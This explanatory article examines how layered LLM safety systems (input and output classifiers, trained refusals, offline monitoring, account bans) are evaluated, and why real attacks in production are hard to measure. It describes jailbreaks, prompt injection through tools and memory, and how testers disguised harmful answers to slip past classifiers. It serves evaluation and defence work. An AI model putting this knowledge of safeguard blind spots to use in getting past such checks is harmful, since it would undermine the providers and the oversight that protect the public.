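# Why layered LLM safety systems are rarely evaluated in production on real attacks

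## What a layered safety system is, and what counts as evaluating it in production

A large language model (LLM) can help with almost any task people can describe, including tasks its provider forbids, such as making biological weapons or malicious software. Some users try to get that help anyway, often with a jailbreak, which is a way of prompting a model to give help its safeguards should prevent. Providers therefore place several safeguards, or layers, around one model so that an attack must get past all of them. This arrangement is called a layered safety system.

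Engineers call the underlying principle defence in depth. It assumes that no single layer is reliable. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a set of mechanisms that are each imperfect but together make the model "very difficult to misuse". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sorts the company's layers into three groups: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and offline detection followed by action against the offender. A classifier here is a model that labels a prompt, a response or a whole conversation as harmful or acceptable.

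### One request, from sign-up to ban

A provider can start defending against misuse when someone opens an account. It knows little beyond the sign-up details, but it has time, since no conversation has begun. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) mentions defences that block fraudulent account creation. In the system card for GPT-5 (the safety document published with the model), OpenAI reserves the right to require payment or identity information from developers before they can query the model. The provider can also use what it learns about an account to set how strict the later defences are. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company rates as higher risk. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes vetting some customers by hand and exempting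 them from the company's real-time classifiers.

The user now sends a prompt, and an input classifier scores it. The classifier has only the incoming text, and it must finish before the user gives up waiting for a reply to begin. It can block the request or trigger a milder intervention. For example, Anthropic sometimes steers the response by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that tells the model how to behave. When a classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic notifies the user and passes the request to an older model.

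If the prompt gets through, the next layer is the model's own trained refusal. Developers train the model on harmful requests until it declines them or answers only in safe generalities. Refusal therefore happens within the model as it generates its reply, with the conversation as context, rather than in a separate program. This layer can affect only that reply. OpenAI trains its biology refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts.

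An output classifier checks the reply. LLMs produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and providers usually stream these to the user, so the classifier has to keep pace. When it stops a response midway, the user may already have read the beginning. How much context the classifier gets also matters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier Anthropic system checked responses without their prompts, and testers learned to disguise harmful answers so that they looked innocent in isolation. The replacement, an "exchange classifier", evaluates each new batch of tokens together with the prompt. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI also monitors the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while generating. A suspicious pattern pauses the stream while another check determines whether the content is harmful.

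Offline monitoring begins after the response has been sent. Because no user is waiting, the provider can use larger classifiers and more material, so Anthropic expects offline classifiers to be able to outperform real-time ones. The company also summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can expose an influence operation whose separate messages all look harmless. Offline monitoring cannot take back an answer, so its value depends on how much help an attacker needs. Anthropic assumed in 2025 that a non-expert building a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which leaves time to notice, but it conceded that its protection is weaker where a little guidance is enough.

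Some flagged accounts go to human reviewers, who see the monitors' findings and can weigh context that a classifier handles badly. For GPT-5, OpenAI used reviewers with expertise in biological threats. The last step is action against the account, which can stop short of a ban. OpenAI may add monitoring, move the account to a stricter configuration, invite the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend the account. In extreme cases it may notify the police. It also tries to stop banned users from returning under new names, which brings the process back to the initial account checks.

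Real systems are less tidy than this sequence. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safeguards that sit outside the model, sorts them by whether they act before, during or after generation, and by whether they judge single tokens, whole messages or whole sessions. OpenAI warns that a user can assemble a harmful project from individually permissible steps spread over several sessions, accounts and products. A layer that judges one message at a time can't detect such a project.

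### Why cost leads to cascades

Anthropic notes that classifiers at a large provider must process trillions of tokens. A classifier good enough to catch disguised requests is itself a language model that costs money to run. Anthropic's first published classifier system added 23% to the computation needed to run the model. The exchange classifier was more robust than its predecessor but cost about 50% more.

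A cascade is the usual way out. A cheap classifier screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more expensive one, which makes the decision. The cheap classifier can afford to be jumpy, because its false alarms lead to a second look and not to a refusal. If it costs *a* per exchange, the expensive one costs *b*, and a share *e* of traffic is escalated, the average cost per exchange is

*a* + *e* × *b*.

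In the first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built, the first stage used about a third as much compute per input as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. Because the first stage processed everything, it accounted for about 77% of the total compute. The team therefore replaced it with a linear probe, a very simple classifier that needs almost no extra compute because it reuses activations the protected model has already computed. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic.

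| Anthropic system | Computing cost of the safeguards (earlier system = 100) |
|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 |
| Exchange classifier on all traffic | 150 |
| Cascade with a small language model as first stage | 27.8 |
| Cascade with a linear probe as first stage | 3.5 |

Part of the saving came from a newer, better optimised version of the expensive classifier, which cut costs threefold even without the cascade design.

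In GPT-5, OpenAI's lightweight first-stage classifier determined only whether a conversation concerned biology, and a reasoning model then placed the content in a taxonomy of biological threats. Anthropic's lightweight first stage instead targets jailbreak attempts directly. In both systems, an attack that the first stage passes as harmless never reaches the second, so a test of the second stage alone is weak evidence of how much the cascade catches.

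### Two kinds of attacker

In the attacks discussed so far, the attacker is the user. The jailbreak may be narrow, unlocking one specific behaviour, or universal, working for most questions in a forbidden domain. Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks because a person who has one can keep asking questions in that domain.

In prompt injection, the attacker is a third party rather than the user. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the model act against the user's interests. The user may have asked only for a summary. (OpenAI calls this "indirect" prompt injection and uses "direct" for users who try to override a developer's instructions.) Some of the layers described above do not work against this threat. The account belongs to the victim, so banning it does not stop the attacker, and an input classifier that checks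 only the user's message will miss instructions that arrive later through a tool. The harmful action may also look ordinary, such as sending an email, and be wrong only because the user never asked for it.

Much of the evaluation literature covers only misuse by users. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines its subject as measures that prevent users from eliciting harmful information or actions. A good score on such an evaluation is not evidence that a system resists prompt injection.

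### What the measures mean

Attack success rate is the share of attacks in a test that produce the forbidden result. If testers send 200 attacks, the input classifier lets 60 through, and the model refuses 50 of those, then ten attacks succeed. The attack success rate is 5%, although the classifier alone missed 30% of the attacks. Wang and colleagues distinguish the two figures and call the classifier's failure rate the "pass guardrail rate". Readers can easily misread a published figure when it is unclear which of the two it is.

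The miss rate is the share of real attacks that a layer, or the whole system, fails to stop or flag. Recall is the share caught, or one minus the miss rate. If an attack gets its answer on Monday and offline monitoring flags it on Tuesday, it counts as a successful attack but not as a miss by the whole system. Testers know how many attacks they sent, but a provider can count only the real attacks it caught, not the ones it missed, without further work.

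The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that a system flags or blocks. It trades off against the miss rate, because a classifier set to flag on weaker evidence catches more attacks but also flags more harmless conversations. For Fable 5, Anthropic deliberately widened what it calls the safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway. The base rate is the share of all traffic that is an attack. It strongly affects how likely a flag is to be correct, since false alarms can easily outnumber real attacks when attacks are rare.

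All of these rates depend on what the evaluators count. Cunningham and colleagues report the number of serious jailbreaks found per thousand queries, counting a jailbreak as serious if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. In one of its tests of Astra, OpenAI gives the attacker a budget of attempts and credits the model only if it withstands all of them. The two figures can't be converted into each other, and neither measures the share of real attackers who succeed.

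### Three conditions for a production evaluation

In June 2025, *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) found no systematic evaluation of layered safeguard pipelines. Developers and outside testers have published a good deal since then, and judging that work requires a standard for a full evaluation in production. Such an evaluation seems to require three things: it tests the whole system, it tests the deployed version on live traffic (conversations with actual users), and the attacks come from real adversaries. Each condition rules out a shortcoming that the other two allow, though a study that meets only one can still be careful and useful.

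OpenAI's Production Benchmarks don't meet the whole-system condition. They test models on conversations representative of difficult examples from OpenAI's production data, so the material is close to real use. But OpenAI runs the tests without its system-level safeguards to learn whether the model behaves acceptably unaided, which is sensible. The results therefore describe only one layer, and in the full system the other safeguards might have stopped an answer that the benchmark counts as a failure from reaching a user.

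The deployed-version condition is easy to overlook when a test otherwise looks realistic. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a public challenge in which outsiders attacked a model and its classifiers together, but it noted that these were not the classifiers it later deployed. The deployed classifiers were smaller, and Anthropic was aiming for a lower false positive rate, both of which could make them easier to beat. Even a test of the deployed version goes out of date when the system changes. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 within about two weeks of learning of a bypass.

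A study that used live traffic best illustrates the condition about real adversaries. Cunningham and colleagues put their probe-based cascade into shadow deployment for a month from December 1, 2025, recording its decisions on production traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of traffic. Real attackers may well have been among the users, but the paper does not establish which conversations were attacks, so the miss rate cannot be calculated. The known attacks came from red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat the safeguards), in which recruited testers worked through a set list of eight questions.

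## What a production evaluation would require

A provider that knew which of its conversations were attacks could measure how often each layer misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance that an attack beats every layer as the product of these miss rates, assuming the layers fail independently. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together let through 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, but only if that assumption holds.

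### Layers that fail together

Suppose instead that each layer still misses 10% of attacks, but 5% of attacks use a disguise that defeats all three layers, and the remaining misses are independent. Testing each layer separately would give the same results as before, but about 5% of attacks would now get through the whole system, roughly fifty times as many.

The difference appears only when evaluators test each layer on what the earlier ones let pass. For any three layers, independent or not,

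P(all miss) = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed).

If the layers are independent, each misses 10% of the attacks that reach it. With the shared disguise, the first layer misses 10%, the second 53% and the third 95%, even though the third layer's overall miss rate is the same in both cases. An evaluator therefore needs each layer's miss rate on the attacks that got past the layers before it.

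Real safeguards can make correlated errors or nearly independent ones. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before the agent carries them out. Of 560 actions that should have been blocked, two LLM judges (language models prompted to give a verdict on each action) missed 10.5% each. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time. They did so 5.2% of the time, which means that the second judge missed about half of what the first let through. Yang also paired one of these judges with fixed text-matching rules. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

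Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that a stack is worth:

*n* = ln(share of attacks that all layers miss) / ln(*g*),

where *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. By this measure, the three layers facing the shared disguise are worth 1.3 layers. Under the stricter of Yang's two ways of counting misses, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and a rule layer with a judge was worth 1.9 to 2.1.

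A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to what it added. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing new that three judges together had missed. Independence isn't enough either. The rule layer missed 53% of actions in a set from a domain that the rules did not target, and a layer with that miss rate lets through about half of its partner's misses even if it is independent. Yang found no connection between the errors of rules and judges in the data, but cautions that this doesn't prove there is none. No attacker was adapting to these safeguards either, and someone who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matches.

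Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that judge the same input:

P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the separate miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses. When *ρ* is zero, the formula reduces to the product of the two miss rates. For Yang's two judges, it gives 0.43.

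Estimating that correlation for jailbreaks is hard because different experiments measure different things. A researcher can tailor attacks to each safeguard separately and compare which harmful requests succeed. This shows whether the safeguards are vulnerable to the same requests, but the successful prompts may differ completely. Sending identical prompts to every safeguard instead measures the correlation in the formula. Neither experiment predicts how the assembled system will respond to an attack, because a safeguard that rewrites the prompt changes the input to later ones.

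Alotaibi and Ahmed ran all three experiments. Separate tests of six safeguards around a small open model predicted that 47% of harmful requests would get through the combination. When they attacked the combination itself, 57% did. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so stacking helped, but by less than half as much as predicted. Separate tests also underestimated how often the system would refuse harmless requests. In a seven-safeguard version, at least one safeguard refused 60% of harmless test prompts in separate tests, while the assembled system refused 83%. The model was old and weakly trained to refuse, so these rates are poor evidence about commercial products. The direction of the error is harder to dismiss. Separate tests made the stack look both safer and less intrusive than it was.

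Some of the shared failure may not come from the safeguards' designs. Answers to some requests are easier to extract from a model than others, so any two safeguards tend to fail on the same requests. This explained 71% of the association among safeguards other than the guard classifier in Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment, and 34% on a model with stronger refusal training. Yang's estimates for pairs of judges ranged from 32% to 62%, depending on the method. The cause matters less than the joint miss rate for measuring a deployed system, but it matters for repairs. Replacing one classifier with a differently built one won't help much if both fail because the model answers so readily.

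Miss rates also depend on the attacker. The strongest safeguard in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack, a guard classifier, let through 3% of requests under one automated attack and 19% under another that used a thirtieth of the search budget. A conditional miss rate measured against hired testers may therefore not hold for the people who attack a live service. As recently as November 2026, *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) listed as a key unanswered question whether protection layers fail independently enough to provide real assurance.

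### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Testers can write as many attacks as they want, but attacks may be extremely rare in live traffic. For example, a hypothetical service might have 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are attacks. A safeguard with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag about 90 of those attacks, along with about 100,000 harmless conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
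|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |
| Total | 100,089 | 9,899,911 | 10,000,000 |

The safeguard is good by most standards, yet only about one in 1,100 of its flags is correct. At one minute per flag, reviewing a day's flags would take more than 200 people eight hours. If nobody can read the review queue, an evaluator should not count sending an action to human review as a catch. In Yang's experiment, excluding those actions raised one judge's miss rate from 1.4% to 9.8%.

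The ten missed attacks are even harder to find. Suppose the provider has people read 10,000 unflagged conversations drawn at random. Since roughly one in a million is a missed attack, they would find none about 99 times in 100. If attacks make up a share *p* of the unflagged conversations, a random sample of *n* contains none with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is approximately e^(−*np*). That probability falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so after finding none, the provider can say with 95% confidence that *p* is below 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

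With 10,000 readings, 3/*n* is 0.03%, and 0.03% of 9.9 million is about 2,970. The audit is compatible with anything from no missed attacks to about 2,970 a day. In the worst case, the safeguard caught 90 of 3,060 attacks, a recall of 3%, so even after 10,000 careful readings the provider can't tell whether the safeguard is excellent or nearly useless.

Reading more conversations improves the estimate slowly. To show that recall is at least 50%, auditors would have to read about 330,000 unflagged conversations without finding an attack. They could spread this over a month, at 11,000 a day, but only if neither the safeguards nor the attackers changed during that time, and providers can replace a classifier in less than a month. The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise any attack they read, which is doubtful when an attack looks innocent in isolation or spans several accounts.

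Computer security researchers ran into the same arithmetic long before LLMs. In August 2000 Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, analysed systems that raise an alarm when someone breaks into a computer network. He imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers one or two attempted intrusions. Treating ten records as one event gives 100,000 events and at most two intrusions. Bayes' theorem then gives the chance that an alarm is genuine:

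P(attack | alarm) = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*),

where *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. With perfect recall and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, 66% of alarms are genuine. Lowering recall to 70% reduces this only to 58%. But raising the false positive rate to one in 1,000 brings it down to about 2%, even with perfect recall. At low base rates, the false positive rate largely decides whether an alarm is worth reading. In the LLM example, it would have to fall from 1% to about nine in a million before half the flags were correct.

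Axelsson also considered the person who receives the alarms. No experiments on this existed in computer security, so he drew on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. They suggested that most people would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false. *Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012), a set of lecture slides, repeats the resulting advice to compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions one expects to detect, rather than with the number of harmless events. A false positive rate of 1% sounds small only when false alarms are compared with harmless events.

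The later *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between acting on every alarm and ignoring them all. LLM providers can likewise let evidence build up on an account before they act, and a cascade applies similar logic to single conversations. In the example, attacks make up about one in 1,100 of the conversations the first stage flags, compared with one in 100,000 of all conversations, so the next stage's task is much easier. Neither approach recovers the ten attacks that the first stage missed.

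### Ways to find more of the misses

Most designs that improve on reading conversations at random depend on logging every layer's decision, including decisions that didn't affect the outcome. Much of this information is missing in ordinary operation. For example, when an input classifier blocks a prompt, the model never answers, so the output classifier has no reply to score. The provider can fill such gaps by generating replies to blocked prompts without delivering them. In a cascade, it can also have the second, more compute-intensive stage score a random share of what the first stage passed.

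The log must also record which version of each safeguard made the decision. Yang requested a particular model as one of the judges and received a different version in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the switch was visible only in a field naming the served model. Without such a field, an evaluator could mistake a change in the safeguard for a change in the attackers.

Even a complete log records the system's verdicts but not whether they were correct. It also can't show what an attacker would have done next if an earlier layer had not intervened. People often rewrite a blocked prompt and try again, so withholding the reply to a first attempt is weak evidence of whether the attacker would eventually have succeeded. Privacy commitments also limit what a provider may keep.

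In a **shadow deployment**, the candidate safeguard evaluates all live traffic, but nobody acts on its decisions. This requires enough computing power to run it alongside the existing system, and people to label the results. The most informative cases are those where the two disagree, because a conversation that only the candidate flags may be an attack that the existing system missed. The method exposes users to no additional risk and realistically estimates how often the safeguard would interrupt them. However, it is likely to overestimate security, because attackers have no reason to work around a safeguard that never stops them and may find a way past it once it starts blocking.

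**Weighted audits** have human reviewers read a larger share of the suspicious traffic, then correct for the uneven sampling by dividing each finding by its probability of selection. Suppose a risk score from a separate model places eight of the ten missed attacks among the 10,000 most suspicious unflagged conversations. An auditor who reads a random half of this group should find about four. Each conversation had a one-in-two chance of selection, so each attack found counts as two, and the estimate for the group is about eight.

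The auditor has 5,000 readings left for the other 9.89 million conversations, so each reading represents about 1,980 of them. Even if the auditor finds no missed attacks in those readings, there could still be up to about 5,900 among the 9.89 million, by the rule of three. So the weighted audit finds missed attacks that a uniform audit would almost certainly overlook, but it gives a weaker guarantee about attacks with low risk scores. It works well only if the risk score helps predict which attacks the safeguard misses, and a score built from the same data as the safeguard may not.

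The image-sharing platform Pinterest has run a system of this kind in production. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company estimates the share of views that go to forbidden content. Every day the system samples content, favoring items with more views and higher risk scores, and an LLM labels the sample. This found 6 to 11 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. Pinterest uses the labels only for measurement and keeps them separate from the models that enforce its rules, so a change in enforcement does not silently redefine what counts as a violation. It saves the sampling weights and the versions of models and policies. When it updates the risk score, it runs the old and new scores side by side to check that the estimates agree.

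Weighting the sample more heavily toward high risk scores doesn't always help. In a simulation, Dobi and colleagues found that sampling in proportion to the risk score narrowed the uncertainty by about 46%. When they raised the score to the fourth power, the uncertainty became 2.9 times as wide, because a few unlikely selections with huge weights dominated the result. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) addresses the same problem for deployed classifiers in general, when the error rate must be estimated with a small labelling budget.

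Labelling errors are a bigger obstacle when attacks are as rare as those in the example. Dobi and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest as violations, about half of all measured violations are false. In the LLM example, such a labeller would report around ten attacks in a random sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations, although the expected number of real attacks is 0.01. Evaluators who know the labeller's error rates can correct for them statistically, but even a tiny error in the assumed false positive rate could exceed the attack rate itself, so experts would have to confirm every positive.

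**Planted attacks** avoid the base-rate problem because the evaluator knows how many there are. Authorised testers send known attacks through accounts that look ordinary, and the provider counts how many the full live system stops or flags. If the system catches all 300 planted attacks in a test, the rule of three puts its miss rate on attacks of that kind below 1%. Testers can follow each attack through every layer, including human review, as long as the reviewers do not know which accounts are tests.

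A provider that tests its defence by planting mostly machine-written attacks could get a very flattering result. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits one such defence and reports its recall by the source of the malicious examples. (The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting models to outside tools.) The defence caught 99.9% of examples labelled synthetic, 97.0% of those transformed from other material, and 86.2% of original malicious records. Its miss rate was more than a hundred times higher on the originals than on the synthetic examples, so the overall recall of 94.8% depended on the mixture.

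After building a better classifier, a provider can **replay old traffic** through it to look for attacks that the earlier version missed. This requires stored conversations and reviewers to check what the new classifier finds. The attacks are real, and the provider can repeat the search whenever its tools improve. But the new classifier may miss some of the same attacks as the old one, and the stored conversations show how people attacked the old system. Replay can also hide losses if the provider looks only at new detections. *STRAL* (2026), a study of detectors for security alerts, replayed streams of recorded events through versions that it updated along the way. In each of five samples from one dataset, the updated detector had higher recall than the unchanged one, but it lost some earlier detections and raised more false alarms. An evaluator should therefore count what each version catches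 that the other misses.

In a **staggered rollout**, a random share of accounts gets the new safeguard first and is compared with the rest. Unlike shadow deployment, this shows how users and attackers respond to an active safeguard. If the existing system misses ten attacks a day and the new one would miss five, splitting the accounts in half would usually reveal the difference in about ten days, provided someone could count the misses. Counting them requires a separate method of finding successful attacks that works equally well in both groups. Attackers can also spoil the comparison by opening several accounts and using the one where attacks are easiest. The new safeguard would then seem to deter attacks when it had only moved them to the other group.

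The last design estimates how many attacks nobody found. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a later catch. **Capture–recapture** applies the same reasoning to detectors. Suppose one detector finds 80 confirmed attacks and another finds 50, with 40 on both lists. The second detector found half of the first one's cases. If it also finds half of all attacks, its 50 cases imply a total of 100:

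(80 × 50) / 40 = 100.

The two detectors found 90 distinct attacks between them, so about ten remain. This estimate needs only two lists and a reliable way to match and confirm cases, but it assumes that the detectors find attacks independently. If they share blind spots, the estimate is too low. Another 100 attacks that neither detector could recognise would change neither the lists nor the estimate.

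Capture–recapture can be checked against Yang's figures, because the true number of dangerous actions is known to be 560. Each of the two judges that missed 10.5% caught 501, and 471 of these were caught by both. The method estimates a total of 533, only two more than the 531 that the judges found between them, when they had actually missed 29. Applying it to the rule layer and one of these judges gives 561, which is almost exactly right. The method's accuracy therefore depends on how different the detectors are. Two language models reading the same text are a poor choice. An output classifier and an investigation that starts from payment records or outside reports would probably be better, though even then it seems safest to treat the estimate as a minimum.

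### Switching a layer off

The most direct way to measure how much harm a safeguard prevents would be to switch it off for a random share of users and see how much more harm results. This is hard to justify when the harm is severe. The experiment is informative only if it lets some attacks succeed, and most of the people who might be harmed are third parties who never agreed to take part. For safeguards against biological weapons, the harm from one additional successful attack could outweigh the value of any measurement.

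Leaving an unmeasured layer in place also has drawbacks. In the example, it interrupts or flags about 100,000 harmless conversations a day, and the provider may rely on protection that isn't there. So the case against removing it is weaker when the possible harm is small and reversible, and when logs show that other layers independently caught everything it caught. Even then, a provider would need a way to notice damage quickly and restore the layer.

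Other designs provide much of the same information at less risk. A staggered rollout compares a new safeguard with the existing level of protection, so nobody is less protected than before. Providers can also remove layers for authorised testers only. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave government testers in the United States and Britain direct access to classifier scores and versions of its models that ranged from unprotected to fully safeguarded. The testers could develop an attack on the unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger defences. If evaluators record how far each attack gets in each version, they can estimate what a layer contributes without weakening protection for the public. However, the attackers in such a test are invited experts who have far more information than most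 real attackers.

### Harm enabled, and the UK principles

An accurate count of the filters an attacker passed can still be misleading. One person might get past every layer twenty times and obtain only what a library book contains, while another succeeds once and obtains the missing step in a dangerous project. The first case would count as the more serious failure if judged by attack success rate. An evaluation should therefore measure how much the system helped the attacker and how long that help took to get.

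*An example safety case for safeguards against misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues) describes one way to do this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. In the paper's example, threat experts first assemble a representative set of harmful requests. Red-teamers then try to get answers, and the developer plots the time each one spends against the number of requests fulfilled. The developer adjusts these curves for safeguards it assessed separately, such as account bans, since someone who loses an account after an hour can't carry on as a tester would. The adjusted curves go into an "uplift model", which estimates how far the remaining obstacles would discourage real attackers and how much harm to expect.

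This brings the evaluation closer to the decision a provider has to make, but it adds assumptions about how many people will try to misuse the system, how persistent they are and what they could do with the answers. Dependence between safeguards is also a problem again, because the example tests components separately and combines the results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a post about the work, that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical. Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiments suggest that combining separate results can make a system look safer than it is. A developer could at least check the combined estimate against a smaller test of the complete system. Because conditions can change, the safety case requires the developer to monitor risk continuously after release, for instance through a programme that rewards people for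 reporting jailbreaks, and to respond if the estimated risk becomes unacceptable.

AISI has also published a general procedure for evaluating safeguards against misuse, *Principles for safeguard evaluation*. It asks developers to start by stating what the safeguards must achieve, preferably specifying the attackers they have in mind and their assumptions about them. For example, a policy that users may not use the model for cyberattacks would become a testable requirement that safeguards prevent them from doing so.

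The developer then lists the safeguards it plans to use. AISI distinguishes safeguards that stop someone with access from getting harmful help, those that deny access altogether, and those that keep the other safeguards effective over time. Next, the developer documents evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, which may include red-teaming, tests on fixed datasets and automated attacks. Third parties should gather some of this evidence or assess the developer's own. Fourth, the developer plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can undermine a result that was sound at release. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements now and will keep meeting them. AISI sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing a version with sensitive details removed.

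The procedure would make evaluations much easier to compare and criticise. It does not set a maximum miss rate, and it allows evidence about either individual safeguards or the combined system. A developer could follow all five steps using only laboratory evidence, without measuring anything on live traffic. The designs described above would fit best in the third step, as evidence that the safeguards are sufficient, and in the fourth, as a way to notice when they no longer are.

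The AI governance research organisation GovAI finds a similar gap in its technical report *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The report says that today's evaluations focus largely on model-level safeguards and do not cover the whole stack, including access controls and monitoring after release. It recommends that developers report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs when they do, which would link getting past the filters to the harm this enables. It also recommends separate results for each major way of offering a model, because safeguards can differ between access tiers and platforms. A provider with a consumer app, a developer interface and a programme for vetted researchers would therefore need to evaluate three systems, even if all three run the same model.

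## Controlled tests of layered systems

Laboratory tests avoid most of these measurement problems. Researchers choose the attacks, so they know which prompts are harmful and how many there are. They can send the same attack to ten versions of a system, or remove one layer at a time, without endangering the public. They also don't need access to private conversations, so a university group with open models and a single graphics card can do useful work. But the researchers also choose the target, the number of attempts and the definition of success, and each of these choices can greatly change the result.

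### Two tests with very low attack success

*A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) tested two defences built from cooperating language models. In one, a guard model checks each draft answer before the user sees it. In the other, a coordinator model inspects the request first and either refuses it or passes it on. The team ran 55 attacks in eight categories, such as attempts to override instructions or extract data, against two small open models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B. The paper reports that attacks succeeded in 27.5% of 200 runs without a defence and in none of 200 runs with one.

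This is weaker evidence than it looks. Each multi-agent defence faced only 15 different attacks, which the researchers repeated to make 50 runs. Even if those 15 were a random sample of all attacks, stopping every one would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 18%. The researchers tested the other 25 attacks on a simple filter that used patterns from their own attack collection, and it stopped them all too. Since a list of known patterns did as well as the multi-agent defences, the test can't show that the extra language models add anything. The paper also gives no false positive rate, so a system that refused every request would have earned the same score. Wang and colleagues find this omission common in the literature.

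*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's best-known laboratory result, from a much larger test. The researchers protected a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with input and output classifiers trained to recognise requests about chemical weapons. They generated jailbreak attempts for ten forbidden questions by combining known techniques with new ones, and discarded any prompt that failed even against a model without safety training. According to Anthropic's summary, the test used 10,000 synthetic prompts. With trained refusal alone, 86% of the attempts succeeded, and adding the classifiers cut this to 4.4%.

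To avoid testing the classifiers on familiar material, the team held out 5,681 attempts whose techniques had not been used to vary the training data. However, it set the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible, within limits on false positives, in the larger collection that included the held-out attempts. This probably inflates the result somewhat. The test also covered only ten questions in one domain, and its attacks were limited to those Anthropic could think of by early 2025.

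### Which layer stopped the attack?

Sharma and colleagues also added their layers one at a time, testing them on a random 10% of the prompts from a programme in which outsiders had tried to defeat an earlier version of the system.

| Safeguards in place | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Trained refusal | about 14% |
| Trained refusal and input classifier | 2% |
| Trained refusal, input classifier and output classifier | 0.5% |

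In both tests, trained refusal stopped a similar share of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, about one in eight here and one in seven in the synthetic test. Used alone, it let through 14% of attacks here and 86% in the synthetic test. The rate was lower here because many of the outsiders had distorted their questions so heavily to get past the classifiers that even a model with no safeguards rarely gave a useful answer. The share of attacks that a layer stops among those that reach it is therefore easier to compare across tests than the overall success rate.

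By that measure, the input classifier stopped about 86% of the attacks that got past the model's refusals, and the output classifier stopped 75% of the rest. These figures apply only to this order of layers, because an output classifier placed behind refusal alone would have received different attacks.

Another approach is to record what stopped each attack. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues (2026) did this in *ChannelGuard* for systems in which several LLM agents divide up a task and pass text to one another. In more than 5,700 runs with five models, they placed malicious instructions in user prompts, tool results and stored memory. An attack counted as successful if a harmless marker appeared in the final answer. None of the 90 tool and memory attacks succeeded against either GPT-5, running on Microsoft's Azure cloud, or Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Azure's filter stopped 54 of the 90 attacks on GPT-5,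 while Claude resisted all 90 without a provider filter. A developer who saw only the success rates could switch from GPT-5 on Azure to Claude without realising that the system had lost a filter.

Such records show which layer acted, but not whether the system needed it. ChannelGuard is a set of filters that compare text with 20 known attack phrases whenever the text moves between parts of the system. In tests on Llama 3.1, the filters were credited with stopping all 90 attacks, but they didn't improve the outcome because the model had also resisted all 90 without them.

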